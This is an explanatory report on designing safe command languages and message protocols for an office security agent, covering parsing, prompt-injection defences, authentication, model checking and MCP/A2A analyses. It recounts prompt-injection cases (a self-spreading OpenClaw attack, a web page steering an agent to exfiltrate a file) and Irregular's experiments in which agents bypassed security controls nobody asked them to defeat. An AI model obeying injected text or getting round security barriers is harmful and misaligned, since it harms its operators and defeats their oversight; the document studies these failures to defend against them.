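An attacker can sometimes do damage before the agent interprets a message. The parser, the program that turns incoming text into structured data, may run out of memory on a malformed message or read it differently from the sender's parser. O'Connor designed CBCL, the Common Business Communication Language, to rule out such faults while letting agents extend the language as they work.

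CBCL is a deterministic context-free language. A parser for such a language reads from left to right, keeps track of open brackets, and never has to choose between two structures. Every valid message therefore has exactly one structure, and all correct parsers find the same one. More powerful classes of language do not guarantee this, and in the most powerful, no program can decide for every message whether it is valid.

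Agents can define new message types in terms of CBCL's eight basic ones and teach them to each other. An agent accepts a new definition only if it passes three checks:

- The definition must not refer to itself, either directly or through other definitions.
- It must declare its limits, with at most 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters of expanded text and one second for verification.
- It must not change the meaning of the eight basic types.

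O'Connor used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check 176 theorems about the design. One of them is that the language stays in its class however many definitions an agent installs. Parsing and checking a simple message takes under 400 billionths of a second on a current desktop processor.

The drawback is that a CBCL definition cannot compare one field with another or match a reply with an earlier message. The agent's own program would therefore have to enforce the requirement from the hazard analysis that the agent ignore a RELEASE older than the latest ISOLATE for the same machine.

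O'Connor also states that CBCL ensures the form of messages but not agreement on what they mean. Definitions can include examples of use, and a receiving agent can check that it expands them in the same way. Two agents could still parse "isolate" identically and disagree on whether a laptop with a working wireless connection is isolated.

An office with six commands does not need CBCL, because a list of permitted values is simpler. CBCL is worth considering when agents have to add new terms while they are operating and nobody has time to approve each one.

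### Testing whether two agents mean the same thing

CBCL leaves open whether two agents apply a word to the same things. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this. Both agents receive the same set of events and judge whether a term applies to each, answering yes, no or "neutral". All their answers go into a public record. An event counts as a contradiction if one agent answers yes and the other no.

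The observed share of contradictions may be low by luck, so the protocol calculates an upper bound on the true share. With k events on which both agents gave a definite answer, and a share p of contradictions among them, the bound is:

u = [p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

For 95 per cent confidence, z is 1.645. The protocol certifies a term if u is no higher than a chosen threshold and both agents gave definite answers often enough. The agents then use only certified terms for decisions on which they must agree.

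With a threshold of 5 per cent, two agents that never contradict each other still need 52 comparisons to certify a term. A single contradiction raises the number to 87. In the office, the operator and the agent would have to judge at least 52 machines independently before "infected" could count as a shared term. This might take an afternoon for one word, which makes it unrealistic for a large vocabulary.

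Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated pairs of agents with six colour terms. When one agent's meanings had drifted moderately, contradictions fell from 7.4 to 2.1 per cent once the agents used only certified terms. When the meanings were random, contradictions fell from 40.7 to 1.8 per cent, but mainly because the agents had almost no terms left to use; in 95 of 100 runs the protocol certified none. The protocol was right to reject these terms, but doing so did not repair the mismatch in meaning. Even agents with identical rules kept only 3.8 of the six terms on average, because of random errors in the answers and the limited number of tests.

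The researchers then trained two copies of a small language model to moderate content differently. Two of six terms, "benign" and "sensitive", passed, and contradictions fell from 5.3 to 2.6 per cent. The latter figure represents only one or two contradictions, because two terms applied once each to 50 test events give at most 100 comparisons.

Certificates also go out of date. In the simulation, a change in one agent's meanings raised the rate of contradictions among certified terms from 2.2 to 4.6 per cent, until new tests removed the affected term. An office should therefore repeat the tests whenever it updates its agent's model.

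The protocol has three further limits. It certifies single terms, so agents can agree on "high" and on "risk" and still disagree on "high-risk". It assumes honest answers. It also measures agreement, not correctness. Two agents that rely on the same faulty scanner will agree on every wrong verdict.

### What prose leaves open

Language models can take commands in ordinary prose, and most agents built on them also communicate with each other in prose. Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in wording among the weaknesses of such agents. Two operators who give the same order in different words may get different results.

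*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that prose is fundamentally unsuitable for messages between models. A model represents its task internally as long lists of numbers. Many different internal states lead to the same sentence, so the receiver cannot recover the sender's state from it. The paper argues that these losses of information add up over several rounds and the agents drift apart.

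This argument would also count against ISOLATE 17, which discards far more of the sender's state than a paragraph of prose does but is the safer command. The agent needs only the details on which the action depends, and a fixed format ensures that the operator has supplied them. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge the main advantage of prose, which is that people can read it and step in.

Agent developers often put the prose inside a structured message. When one agent hands a task to another, the message may have separate fields for the sender, the task and the expected result. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, also uses structured messages. Zhou and colleagues observe that such protocols still depend on human language for their content. KQML had the same weakness thirty years ago, because it defined the message format well but left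 the content undefined. The instruction "isolate the infected machines until morning" still has eight readings when it is placed in a "task" field.

A structured handoff helps when its fields require the details that matter. Ji and colleagues found that omitting the target does more harm than omitting any other detail, so a field for the workstation number would help more than one for background information.

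An agent can also ask the operator to clarify an order. The eight readings in the office come from three open points, so three yes-or-no answers settle what the order means. The agent could also translate the prose into fixed-format messages and show them to the operator for approval: three ISOLATE commands, for workstations 17, 42 and 96, with no RELEASE until the operator sends one. The operator can then write freely, while only the six commands reach the part of the system that acts. This takes time, and it fails if the operator approves the translation without reading it. The designers must also decide what the agent does while it waits if nobody is there to answer its questions.

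### Commands and data in the same text

Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, and misread many commands, because they cannot reliably identify what kind of text they are processing. A language model receives the operator's order, the contents of files and the results of its tools as one continuous text. Labels can mark the parts, but the model has to learn to treat each part according to its label, and it does not always do so.

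In a fixed-format channel, the position of a piece of text determines its role. Whatever appears in the workstation field is either a workstation number or an error. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending the query and the user's input separately, so the database never executes the input.

O'Connor cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, succeeded in 64.5 per cent of attempts. The model could not distinguish its owner's instructions from other incoming text. O'Connor argues that CBCL addresses this root cause because its parser never confuses instructions with data. The parser does keep the two separate, but a CBCL message can contain a free-text string, and if the agent passes that string to a language model, the model may still follow instructions in it. O'Connor's guarantees cover only parsing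 and the expansion of definitions, not what the agent does next.

Developers have tried to restore the separation in two ways. The first is to train the model to give less weight to text that arrives through its tools. Nothing else in the system has to change, but the protection still depends on the model's judgement.

The second approach is to divide the work between two models. One model receives only the operator's command and writes the plan. The other reads files and web pages, cannot use tools, and returns its findings as data. An ordinary program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks uses that the rules forbid. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described such a system, CaMeL, in 2025. In a standard test with tasks such as handling email and bank payments, it completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared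 with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent.

Besides ruling out some tasks, this design requires somebody to write the rules and prevents the planning model from freely revising its plan in response to what the other model reads, an ability that is often the reason for using an agent. These drawbacks are acceptable for the office. The reading model might examine the files on workstation 17 and return one of three values: infected, clean or unknown. A hostile sentence in one of those files could then produce a false "clean", but it could not release workstation 42 or change the agent's limits. The attack could still mislead the agent about its situation, which is a serious but much smaller problem.

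### The case for stating the purpose

The evidence so far favours small languages. The best argument against them comes from the armed forces, which have extensive experience of orders that no longer fit the circumstances. Under mission command, superiors state the purpose and let subordinates choose the method, on the view that no superior can foresee everything. If the situation changes and there is no time to ask, a subordinate who was told only what to do must either carry out an order that no longer serves its purpose or do nothing.

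The same applies in the office. Suppose the operator isolates workstations 17, 42 and 96 because the payroll run must finish by 06:00 and the infection must not reach the payroll machine. At midnight the infection appears on workstation 43, which shares a folder with that machine. An agent that knows the reason for the commands will deal with workstation 43 at once, but one that has received only three ISOLATE commands may treat the new infection like any other alert.

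Stating a command's purpose also helps to catch mistakes, although the extra text can itself be misunderstood. Fixed-format messages contain little that would reveal an error, as with Phobos 1. If the operator types 71 instead of 17 but adds that the aim is to stop an infection confirmed by scans, the agent can see that workstation 71 has a clean scan and query the order.

An agent that plans for itself needs to know the purpose of a command. If the designer relies only on short commands that leave the purpose out, the agent will substitute its standing goals or something it learnt in training. The operator can then give precise commands but has no influence on how the agent handles anything the command language does not cover.

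Recent experience shows what language-model agents can do when they have a purpose and few limits. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that across dozens of breaches, agents improvised ways to reach objectives that people had set. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, by the security company Irregular, describes the same pattern in experiments on a simulated company network. The agents had routine tasks, such as retrieving a document or downloading a file. In a meaningful fraction of runs, they bypassed security controls that blocked them, although nobody had asked them to.

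The agents' instructions contained common motivational phrases, saying for instance that the task was urgent or that the agent should find a way to proceed after an error. Irregular concluded that such wording made the agents more inclined to try to get round security barriers and less inclined to report them. The company lists three other contributing factors (unrestricted tools, the obstacles themselves and pressure between agents), so it is unclear how much effect the wording had on its own.

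These cases do not refute mission command, because a military order given under it also includes constraints. The subordinate has also learnt through training and discipline which methods are unacceptable. An operator who tells an agent to keep the payroll running whatever happens has stated the purpose but not the constraints or the unacceptable methods.

### Fixed fields for limits, prose for purpose

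A designer can combine the two approaches by giving each kind of information the form that suits it. In the office, an order could consist of one or more of the six commands, a set of fixed fields for limits, and a sentence of prose. The order for the night might look like this:

- Commands: ISOLATE 17, ISOLATE 42, ISOLATE 96
- Further machines the agent may isolate: at most 5
- Machines it must not isolate: 3 (payroll)
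- Permission for further isolations ends: 07:00
- Purpose: "Keep the infection away from the payroll machine, which must finish its run by 06:00."

The combination needs two rules. The prose may guide the agent's choice among permitted actions but never widen the limits. A program outside the agent must enforce the fields, because otherwise they are only more text for the model to interpret.

The table compares this order with the two simpler designs. In all three, the agent may also act on its own initiative. In the two that use fixed commands, it takes orders only in that format.

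| What happens | Fixed commands only | Prose only | Combined order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The infection reaches workstation 43 | The agent acts on its standing goals and may attend to another alert first | The agent probably isolates 43 | The agent isolates 43, the first of its five |
| The infection reaches ten more machines | The agent may isolate all ten, or none | The agent may isolate all ten and the payroll machine | The agent isolates five and calls the operator |
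| The operator typed 71 for 17 | The agent isolates a clean machine | The agent may notice that the order and the purpose do not fit | The agent can notice the mismatch and query the order |
| A file contains a sentence that claims to lift all limits | The agent receives no valid command, but may misjudge the machine | The agent may obey it | The limits hold, but the agent may waste its five isolations |

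The combined order does best in the first and third cases. In the fourth, it limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, because a misled agent can still isolate five clean machines. That would disrupt five people, but the office can recover.

The second case shows the drawback of the limit, because five infected machines stay connected until the operator answers. A supporter of mission command would say that a good subordinate should act in this situation. A higher limit would solve the problem on this night, but it would let a mistaken agent disconnect more of the office on another. Someone has to choose the limit in advance by comparing the harm from infected machines that stay connected with the harm from machines that are disconnected without reason. The choice of language does not determine the right number, but a fixed field at least requires the operator to choose one.

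In view of Irregular's findings, the stated purpose should describe the state the operator wants and leave out exhortations. "The payroll run must finish by 06:00; if this is impossible within the limits, report it and wait" gives the agent an acceptable way to fail, whereas "Make sure payroll finishes, whatever it takes" does not. Designers should test how much such wording changes an agent's behaviour with the model they intend to use, since the comparison in the table comes from reasoning about a design and not from measurement.

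## Designing and verifying the exchange of messages

Even when an order is written in fixed fields, the network may lose it, delay it or deliver it twice, and an attacker may forge it. The protocol for exchanging messages has to handle all of these cases.

### Building the exchange for ISOLATE

Suppose the operator's console sends the agent just "ISOLATE 17", a command to disconnect workstation 17. If the network loses the message, the workstation stays connected and nobody notices. The agent should therefore send an acknowledgement, a reply confirming that the message has arrived. If the console gets no acknowledgement within five seconds, it sends the command again.

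In a readback, the agent repeats the command as it understood it, so the operator can correct a mistake that an acknowledgement would not reveal, such as typing 71 instead of 17. Pilots read clearances back to air traffic controllers for the same reason. The designer has to decide whether the agent waits for the operator to confirm. In the office, it should carry out an ISOLATE at once, since a mistaken disconnection interrupts one person's work, but a late one lets the infection spread. It should wait before a RELEASE, because releasing an infected machine ranked first among the office's risks. An operator who confirms dozens of readbacks a day may stop reading them, so the console should require confirmation only where a mistake could do serious harm.

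Every command also needs a message number, which the agent repeats in its replies. Otherwise, an operator who limits workstation 17 to 50 per cent of normal speed, then to 10 per cent, and receives one acknowledgement cannot tell which command the agent acknowledged. A resent command keeps its original number, so the agent recognises the copy, repeats its earlier reply and takes no further action. New commands get higher numbers so that the agent can tell which of two commands is newer.

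Numbering commands does not protect against a delayed command if the agent has received no later one. Suppose the console loses its connection at 22:00 with an ISOLATE still in its outgoing queue, and delivers it at 08:00, after a technician has cleaned the machine. The agent has seen no higher number, so it disconnects a clean workstation. If the command had carried an expiry time, perhaps two minutes after it was issued, the agent would have refused it. This works only if the clocks of the console and the agent roughly agree. The expiry time also limits only when the agent may start the action, so a port it has closed stays closed until a RELEASE.

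So far, anyone on the network could send a valid RELEASE. To authenticate messages, the console and the agent share a secret key, which the console uses to compute a short code from each message. The agent repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. The code must cover every field, because if it left out the workstation number, an attacker could redirect a genuine RELEASE from workstation 17 to workstation 42.

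An attacker who cannot forge a command may still record one and send it again later, which is called a replay. If the attacker resends Monday's RELEASE for workstation 17 on Thursday, its code is still correct. The agent can reject the command because its number is old and its expiry time has passed, provided the agent keeps its record of the numbers when it restarts.

Commands should also be idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. This protects the office if the agent fails to recognise a duplicate command. For example, closing a port that is already closed changes nothing. LIMIT is less safe to repeat, because if a 60-minute limit arrives again after 50 minutes, the machine stays slow for 110 minutes. The agent can avoid this by counting from when the console first sent the command.

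The complete command then reads: number 4181, version 2 of the command list, ISOLATE, workstation 17, sent 22:00:05, expires 22:02:05, authentication code.

### From received to completed

A reply from the agent can mean at least five things, so it should state which one applies.

| Stage | What the agent can report | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Received | A complete message with a valid code has arrived | The message contains PAUSE, which the agent no longer supports |
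| Understood | The message is an ISOLATE for workstation 17 | The command has expired |
| Accepted | The command is current and within scope, and the agent will attempt it | The network switch does not respond |
| Begun | The agent has told the switch to close the port | The switch reports an error |
| Completed | The switch reports that the port is closed | The machine has a wireless connection as well |

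If the console shows the same green tick for all five, the operator may tell a colleague that workstation 17 is off the network even though the agent has only received the command.

When a command fails, the right response depends on the reason:

- If the network lost the command, the console should resend it with the same number.
- If the agent refused it, resending will bring the same answer. The operator must change the command or have somebody change the agent's scope.
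- If the command arrived too late, the operator should look at the current state of the machine and decide again.

A time-out or a plain "failed" hides these differences. This is especially dangerous if the console retries every failed command with a new number and expiry time, because an outdated command then becomes valid again.

### What silence means

Suppose the network loses each message, in either direction, with probability 0.1, and the console sends a command up to three times. An attempt succeeds only if both the command and the acknowledgement get through, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Each attempt therefore fails with probability 0.19, and all three fail with probability 0.19³, or 0.69 per cent.

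The probability that the network loses all three commands is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. This accounts for about 15 per cent of the cases in which no acknowledgement arrives. In the other 85 per cent, the agent has received the command but its replies were lost, so an operator who concludes from the silence that workstation 17 is still connected will usually be wrong.

This calculation assumes that the losses are independent, meaning that losing one message does not make losing the next more likely. Real links often fail for a while and lose everything. Suppose that the link is dead for all three attempts in 1 per cent of cases. Silence then occurs in 1.68 per cent of cases, and the agent has the command in only 35 per cent of those silent cases. Independence would be a poor assumption on the military networks that Kott and colleagues describe, where an enemy may jam all communication. Checking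 the machine's state in another way, for example by querying the network switch directly, is safer than guessing from the silence.

More messages cannot remove the doubt entirely, as the Two Generals problem shows. Two armies are camped on either side of an enemy and will win only if they attack together. Their generals can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Suppose some finite exchange of messages made each general certain that the other would attack. The sender of the last message cannot know whether it arrived, so he must be willing to attack either way. The other general must then also attack without it, or the plan could fail. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and the same argument removes each earlier message in turn, until the generals are attacking without having communicated at all. So no finite exchange over a channel that can lose messages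 can give both sides certainty.

The office can tolerate this because the operator and the agent do not have to act at the same moment. For a RELEASE, the agent sends a readback, the operator confirms it, and the agent opens the port and reports. If the network loses the confirmation, the port stays closed, but if it loses the report, the port is open without the operator knowing. A further reply would only shift the uncertainty to the other party. The designer can keep the harm small by having the agent leave the machine isolated if it gets no confirmation, and having the operator ask for a report if none arrives.

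### Model checking with eight states

A model checker needs a description of the possible states, the transitions between them, and a property that must hold. For example, in a small version of the office protocol, the operator sends an ISOLATE for workstation 17, gets no acknowledgement, learns that the alert was a false alarm, and sends a RELEASE. This version leaves out the confirmation step, so the agent opens the port without asking.

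Each message is unsent, in transit or delivered, and the port is open or closed, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 conceivable states. The network may hold a message for any length of time and deliver the two messages in either order. A lost message has the same effect as one that stays in transit forever, so it requires no separate state. There are four kinds of transition: the operator sends ISOLATE, the operator sends RELEASE, ISOLATE arrives and the port closes, and RELEASE arrives and the port opens.

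The property is that once RELEASE has arrived, the port is open. Starting from state 1, the checker follows every transition and reaches eight states:

| State | ISOLATE | RELEASE | Port | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsent | Unsent | Open | 2 |
| 2 | In transit | Unsent | Open | 3, 4 |
| 3 | Delivered | Unsent | Closed | 5 |
| 4 | In transit | In transit | Open | 5, 6 |
| 5 | Delivered | In transit | Closed | 7 |
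| 6 | In transit | Delivered | Open | 8 |
| 7 | Delivered | Delivered | Open | – |
| 8 | Delivered | Delivered | Closed | – |

State 8 violates the property, and the checker reports the path to it, 1–2–4–6–8, as a counterexample. The operator sends ISOLATE and then RELEASE, but RELEASE arrives first, while the port is still open. The delayed ISOLATE then closes the port, so a clean machine loses its connection although the operator's last command was to release it. Both commands are idempotent, but that does not prevent the error, because neither arrived twice. An expiry time prevents it only if the delay is longer than the two minutes allowed.

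Numbering the messages fixes the protocol. ISOLATE gets number 1 and RELEASE number 2. For each workstation, the agent records the highest number it has acted on and refuses any command with a lower number. When ISOLATE arrives in state 6, the agent refuses it and the model moves to state 7. State 8 is no longer reachable, and the other seven states satisfy the property. The same rule stops a delayed RELEASE from reconnecting an infected machine. The agent must keep a separate number for each workstation, because otherwise a later command for workstation 42 would block a slightly delayed ISOLATE for workstation 17.

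An agent that ignored every command would also satisfy this property, because the port starts open. The designer therefore needs a second property, that the port is closed whenever ISOLATE has arrived and RELEASE has not. To prove that a command eventually arrives, the designer must also assume that the network does not lose every copy.

The checker covers only the events in the model. If the designer adds a transition in which the agent restarts and loses its numbers, the checker finds a new counterexample. The operator sends both commands, RELEASE arrives, the agent restarts, and then the old ISOLATE arrives and closes the port. The agent can prevent this by saving the numbers to disk before acting on a command.

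Designers seldom list the states themselves. As *Using SPIN* explains, they describe the processes, variables and message channels, and SPIN, a widely used model checker, works out the states. The number of states can still become too large to check. If each of the 200 workstations had its own eight states, the office would have 8²⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 181 digits. Designers would instead check one workstation and show separately that commands for one do not affect another. STOP affects them all, so it needs its own check.

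### Remote Agent

In May 1999, NASA software called Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. It planned its own activities, carried them out and diagnosed faults. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes two checks of Remote Agent's executive, the component that carried out the plans.

The first check, in April and May 1997, used SPIN. The executive ran several tasks at once, and one task might turn on a camera while another turned it off. To prevent such conflicts, each task had to lock the settings it needed. A background program compared these locks with the actual state of the spacecraft and slept when it had nothing to do.

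The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model and used SPIN to check two properties: a task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a setting fails, every task that depends on it must end. SPIN found four errors that violated these properties, all caused by steps of different tasks interleaving in unexpected ways. The analysis also revealed a harmless inefficiency. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, but each search took no more than 20 seconds.

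One of the errors was in the background program, which checked for changes and went to sleep if it found none. It missed any change that occurred after the check but before it was asleep. The researchers proposed making the check and the start of sleep a single step that nothing could interrupt.

Less than 24 hours after Remote Agent took over the spacecraft, the ground team noticed that the program had not carried out a command. Two parts of the program were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send, a condition known as deadlock. The cause was the same error the researchers had found in 1997, in a different part of the code. Testing had uncovered 100 to 200 other bugs over 18 months, but more than 300 hours of tests on the flight system testbed had not triggered this one, because it depended on very precise timing.

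The first check did not cover the faulty code because programmers wrote it after the check had ended. The researchers also aimed to evaluate the method and had no mandate or resources to verify the whole executive.

After the failure, Havelund's group tried to find the error over a weekend without being told where it was. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, and others built a model from them. The model checker found the deadlock in that model. The test was only partly blind, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997.

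The office agent could have the same kind of error. One part of the program might check the number of an ISOLATE and find it valid, but before it closes the port, another part carries out a newer RELEASE. The first part then closes the port, and the result is state 8 again. This error cannot appear in the eight-state model because the model treats the arrival, the check and the action as one step. The designer must either make them one step in the program or model them as separate steps.

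### Commands for drones

Ground stations commonly use the MAVLink protocol to control drones. According to MAVLink's *Command Protocol*, the ground station sends a command with up to seven parameters and resends it if no acknowledgement arrives. The reply "accepted" means that the command is valid and the drone will attempt it. For most commands, the drone does not report completion.

For commands that take longer, the drone reports its progress and then sends a final result. If the command succeeded, the final result is again "accepted", so the word can mean either that the drone will try to carry out the command or that it has finished. If the final result does not arrive in time, the ground station ends the exchange, although the drone may still be carrying out the command.

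The acknowledgement names the type of command but does not contain a message number. *Question about handling command ACK ambiguity* (David, 2025) describes a ground station that orders one flight mode, immediately orders another, and receives one acknowledgement. Hamish Willee, a MAVLink maintainer, replied that the ground station cannot reliably tell which order the drone has acknowledged. A drone should handle one command of each type at a time and reject a second until it is ready. Willee added that commands are idempotent by design, and that a drone may, but need not, reject messages with an older sequence number.

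These rules don't cover the case where a ground station gives up on a command that is still in transit and sends a different one. The old command can then arrive after the new one and take effect, as in the office's counterexample.

Authentication is optional in MAVLink. *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes a 48-bit code computed from a secret key, the message and a timestamp. A random guess has about a 1 in 281 trillion chance of being right. The drone rejects messages that are more than a minute old or older than the previous message from the same sender on the same link. Because the drone checks the order of messages separately on each link, it can still accept a command delayed on a slow radio link after a newer one has arrived over Wi-Fi, as long as the delayed command is less than a minute old.

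This protection depends on the drone's clock and memory. *Timestamp Manipulation-Based GPS Spoofing Attacks on the MAVLink 2.0 Protocol* presents an attack that manipulates the time a drone gets from GPS, without needing the secret key. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the documentation of a widely used autopilot, warns that the drone accepts all messages until somebody sets a key. It also explains that disconnecting the battery usually resets the stored timestamp to the time when somebody last set the key. The drone might then accept a recorded command as new until its clock is right again, much as in the office model with a restart.

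In *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) examined sequences of messages that are each valid but together lead to harm. They formally specified the permitted sequences, with conditions on the values, and used a program between the ground station and the drone to check each message as it arrived.

In one of their cases, a ground station announces how many items a flight plan contains and then sends them. A drone accepted fewer items than announced because waypoints from a failed upload for an earlier flight were still in its memory. Halfway through the mission, it began to follow the old plan. The formal rule requires the drone to request the items in order and report success only after it has received them all.

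The other cases involve settings that are safe individually but cause instability when combined, and a parachute command for which the drone does not enforce the documented conditions. In simulation, the checks increased the delay per message from about 30 to 57 millionths of a second on one autopilot and from 21 to 58 on another. The increase matters little on a radio link that already takes two to five thousandths of a second.

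The parachute rule also shows how a formal check can go wrong. In the text, the drone must be above a minimum altitude, but the formula requires it to be at or below that altitude. A program that enforced the formula would block the parachute at a safe height and permit it too close to the ground. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (2026) aims to generate verified runtime checkers for MAVLink, but even a verified checker would enforce a rule that was written incorrectly.

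### Gaps in MCP and A2A

Agents built on language models increasingly use newer protocols such as MCP, which connects them to tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A), which lets them pass tasks to one another. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 such protocols. Most handle transport and message formats increasingly well but offer little support for clarifying a request or verifying that the receiver has understood it. Developers have to add readbacks themselves, in prompts or in the surrounding program.

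Yuan and colleagues also describe what reliable delivery involves. With "at least once" delivery, the sender repeats a message until it gets an acknowledgement, so the receiver may get duplicates. With "at most once" delivery, the receiver recognises and discards duplicates. If commands are idempotent, repeating them has the same effect as "exactly once" delivery. They also want replies to show whether a failure is final or worth retrying.

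This distinction would separate many refusals from losses, but it does not identify outdated commands. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) describes an A2A task as submitted, then working, and finally completed, failed or cancelled. None of these states means a request arrived too late. If the office used A2A, its designers would have to define their own reason codes for expired and superseded commands, and both sides would have to use them.

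In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) carried out a larger formal analysis of five protocols, including MCP and A2A. They extracted rules from the documentation, translated them into models in TLA+, a formal specification language, and searched the models for violations. Where possible, they replayed the counterexamples against real software.

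They applied 11 kinds of check to each protocol, 55 in all. Ten did not apply or were not carried out, ten passed, and 35 revealed a problem, of which tests on real software confirmed 12. Several of the problems concern the kinds of failure that the ISOLATE exchange has to prevent:

- In MCP, a session can end while the credential that authorised it remains valid. No attacker is needed for this to happen.
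- In A2A, an agent can pass on more authority than it received, because the specification sets no limit on delegation.
- The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) has verified identities and encryption, but its protection against replay is incomplete.

For the office, the MCP problem would mean that someone who obtained a key from an operator's console could still send a RELEASE after the operator had logged out. The agent should reject the key as soon as the session ends.

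Only some of the 35 findings are violations of a standard. Zheng and colleagues distinguish broken requirements, ignored recommendations and missing safeguards that they consider necessary but the specification never mentions. The A2A finding belongs to the last group. In one clear violation, the standard software for MCP did not clean the output of tools, although the specification requires servers to do so. Five test texts containing hostile instructions passed through unchanged.

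The researchers found more problems when they combined protocols. They stated 43 security requirements for eight combinations and found counterexamples to 30 of them. In one real case they cite, an agent read a web page through one MCP server, followed an instruction hidden in the page, read a local file through another server, and sent the contents to the attacker. Every message was valid, and neither server was responsible for preventing the sequence.

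The counterexamples are stronger evidence than the passes because the researchers limited each search to 12 operations and a few agents, and so could have missed a problem that needs a longer sequence. In their earlier paper, Zheng and Zhang also point out that protocols change quickly and that results apply only to the versions examined.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) takes a lighter approach for A2A. It checks messages against specific rules while the agents are running and does not try to cover every possible state. This is more practical in a live system, but it can reveal only errors that occur. The office could use both methods, checking a model before release and incoming messages afterwards.

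### What a verified protocol proves and assumes

With one operator and one workstation, the repaired protocol guarantees that a delayed command never undoes a newer one that the agent has already carried out. This is valuable because ordinary tests may never produce such a delay, but the guarantee depends on assumptions about meaning, implementation and environment.

The model treats ISOLATE as a label for closing a port. The checker cannot settle whether a closed port isolates the machine, because that is a question about what the command means. The TLA+ model of *μACP* (2026), a protocol for agents with limited computing resources, leaves out the message contents. The check confirmed, among other things, that every message had a header of the right length and one of four permitted types, but an ambiguous order could satisfy both conditions.

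The program must also behave like the model. *Kiko* (2026) addresses this by giving agents formal rules for sending and receiving messages. It aims to prove that a system built on these rules reaches only states that the protocol allows, and that developers can build systems that reach any of those states. Without such a proof, designers can replay counterexamples against the finished program, as Zheng and colleagues did. In the office, designers would delay an ISOLATE on a test network, send a RELEASE, and check whether the port stays open.

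The environment includes everything the model assumes, such as a secret key, a working disk and clocks that agree. *μACP*'s proofs assume that agents fail only by crashing, so they don't cover an agent that sends false messages. If an attacker takes over the operator's console, the office protocol will authenticate the attacker's commands and put them in the right order. Adding a second operator would also undermine the guarantee if each console kept its own count, because the agent could no longer tell which of two commands came later. Both consoles would have to get their numbers from one shared counter.

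Designers should list these assumptions alongside the proof and monitor those that can fail in service. The agent can raise an alarm if its clock differs from the console's by more than ten seconds, and abort its startup if it cannot read its stored numbers. Designers should also repeat the check after any change to the command list or the code that handles messages, because the faulty code in Remote Agent was written after its verification.

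## Keeping the agent's picture of its situation correct

The operator of the office agent sends ISOLATE 17. The message arrives once, in the right order and with a valid authentication code, and the agent understands it as the operator meant it. The agent's wiring table places workstation 17 on port 12 of the network switch. But a technician rearranged the cables that morning, and port 12 now serves workstation 3, the payroll machine. The agent closes port 12. Payroll stops, the infected workstation stays connected, and the agent reports that it has isolated workstation 17.

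A clearer command or a better protocol would not have helped, because the error is in the agent's situation model.

### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

In 1995 Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied how pilots keep track of events around them, divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for the task, and predicting what will happen next. Her model described people, but an agent can fail at the same three levels.

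The wiring table is a failure of perception, because the agent never received the information that the cables had moved.

An agent can misunderstand events that it has recorded correctly. Suppose that forty workstations download the monthly software update from the same server at 18:00. The agent records every connection but mistakes the pattern for a spreading infection and isolates all forty machines.

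An agent can have the facts and their meaning right and still fail at projection. At 03:00 the payroll machine has two hours of data left to send and must finish by 06:00. The agent finds a real but minor problem on the machine and halves the machine's speed for four hours, expecting payroll to finish on time. The transfer now takes four hours and ends at 07:00, an hour after the deadline.

Each failure needs a different fix because each agent lacked different information. The first lacked a reading from the switch, the second lacked the calendar of updates, and the third lacked an estimate of how long a transfer takes at half speed. More traffic data would not have helped the second or third agent.

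An adversary can also give the agent false information. Tyugu suggests that Iran captured the RQ-170 drone by feeding it false GPS data, but nobody has publicly established how Iran did it. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* in December 2011 that Iran had cut the drone's control link and then fed it false positions so that it landed there. US officials blamed a malfunction. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and his group at the University of Texas at Austin showed that the technique is possible by misleading a small civilian drone with false GPS signals. Their drone used the open civilian signal, but military receivers can use an encrypted one. Designers should guard against false position data, but the RQ-170 capture does not prove that false GPS data has brought down a military drone.

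### Ten attacks and a hundred false alarms

An agent can misunderstand its situation even with an excellent detector. Suppose the office network produces 10,000 events, of which 10 are real attacks. The detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless events | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
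| Total | 109.8 | 9,890.2 | 10,000 |

The detector flags about 110 events, of which only 9.9 (9 per cent) are attacks. Harmless events are so common that the 1 per cent flagged by mistake outnumber the detected attacks ten to one.

If the 10,000 events are one day's traffic and the false alarms are spread randomly across the 200 workstations, they affect about 79 different machines. An agent that isolated every flagged machine until a technician released it would needlessly disconnect more than a third of the office's workstations each day.

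Catching more attacks hardly raises the share of flags that are real. Even if the detector caught every attack, that share would be 9.1 per cent. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises it to about 50 per cent, so a buyer comparing detectors should look at the false-alarm rate first.

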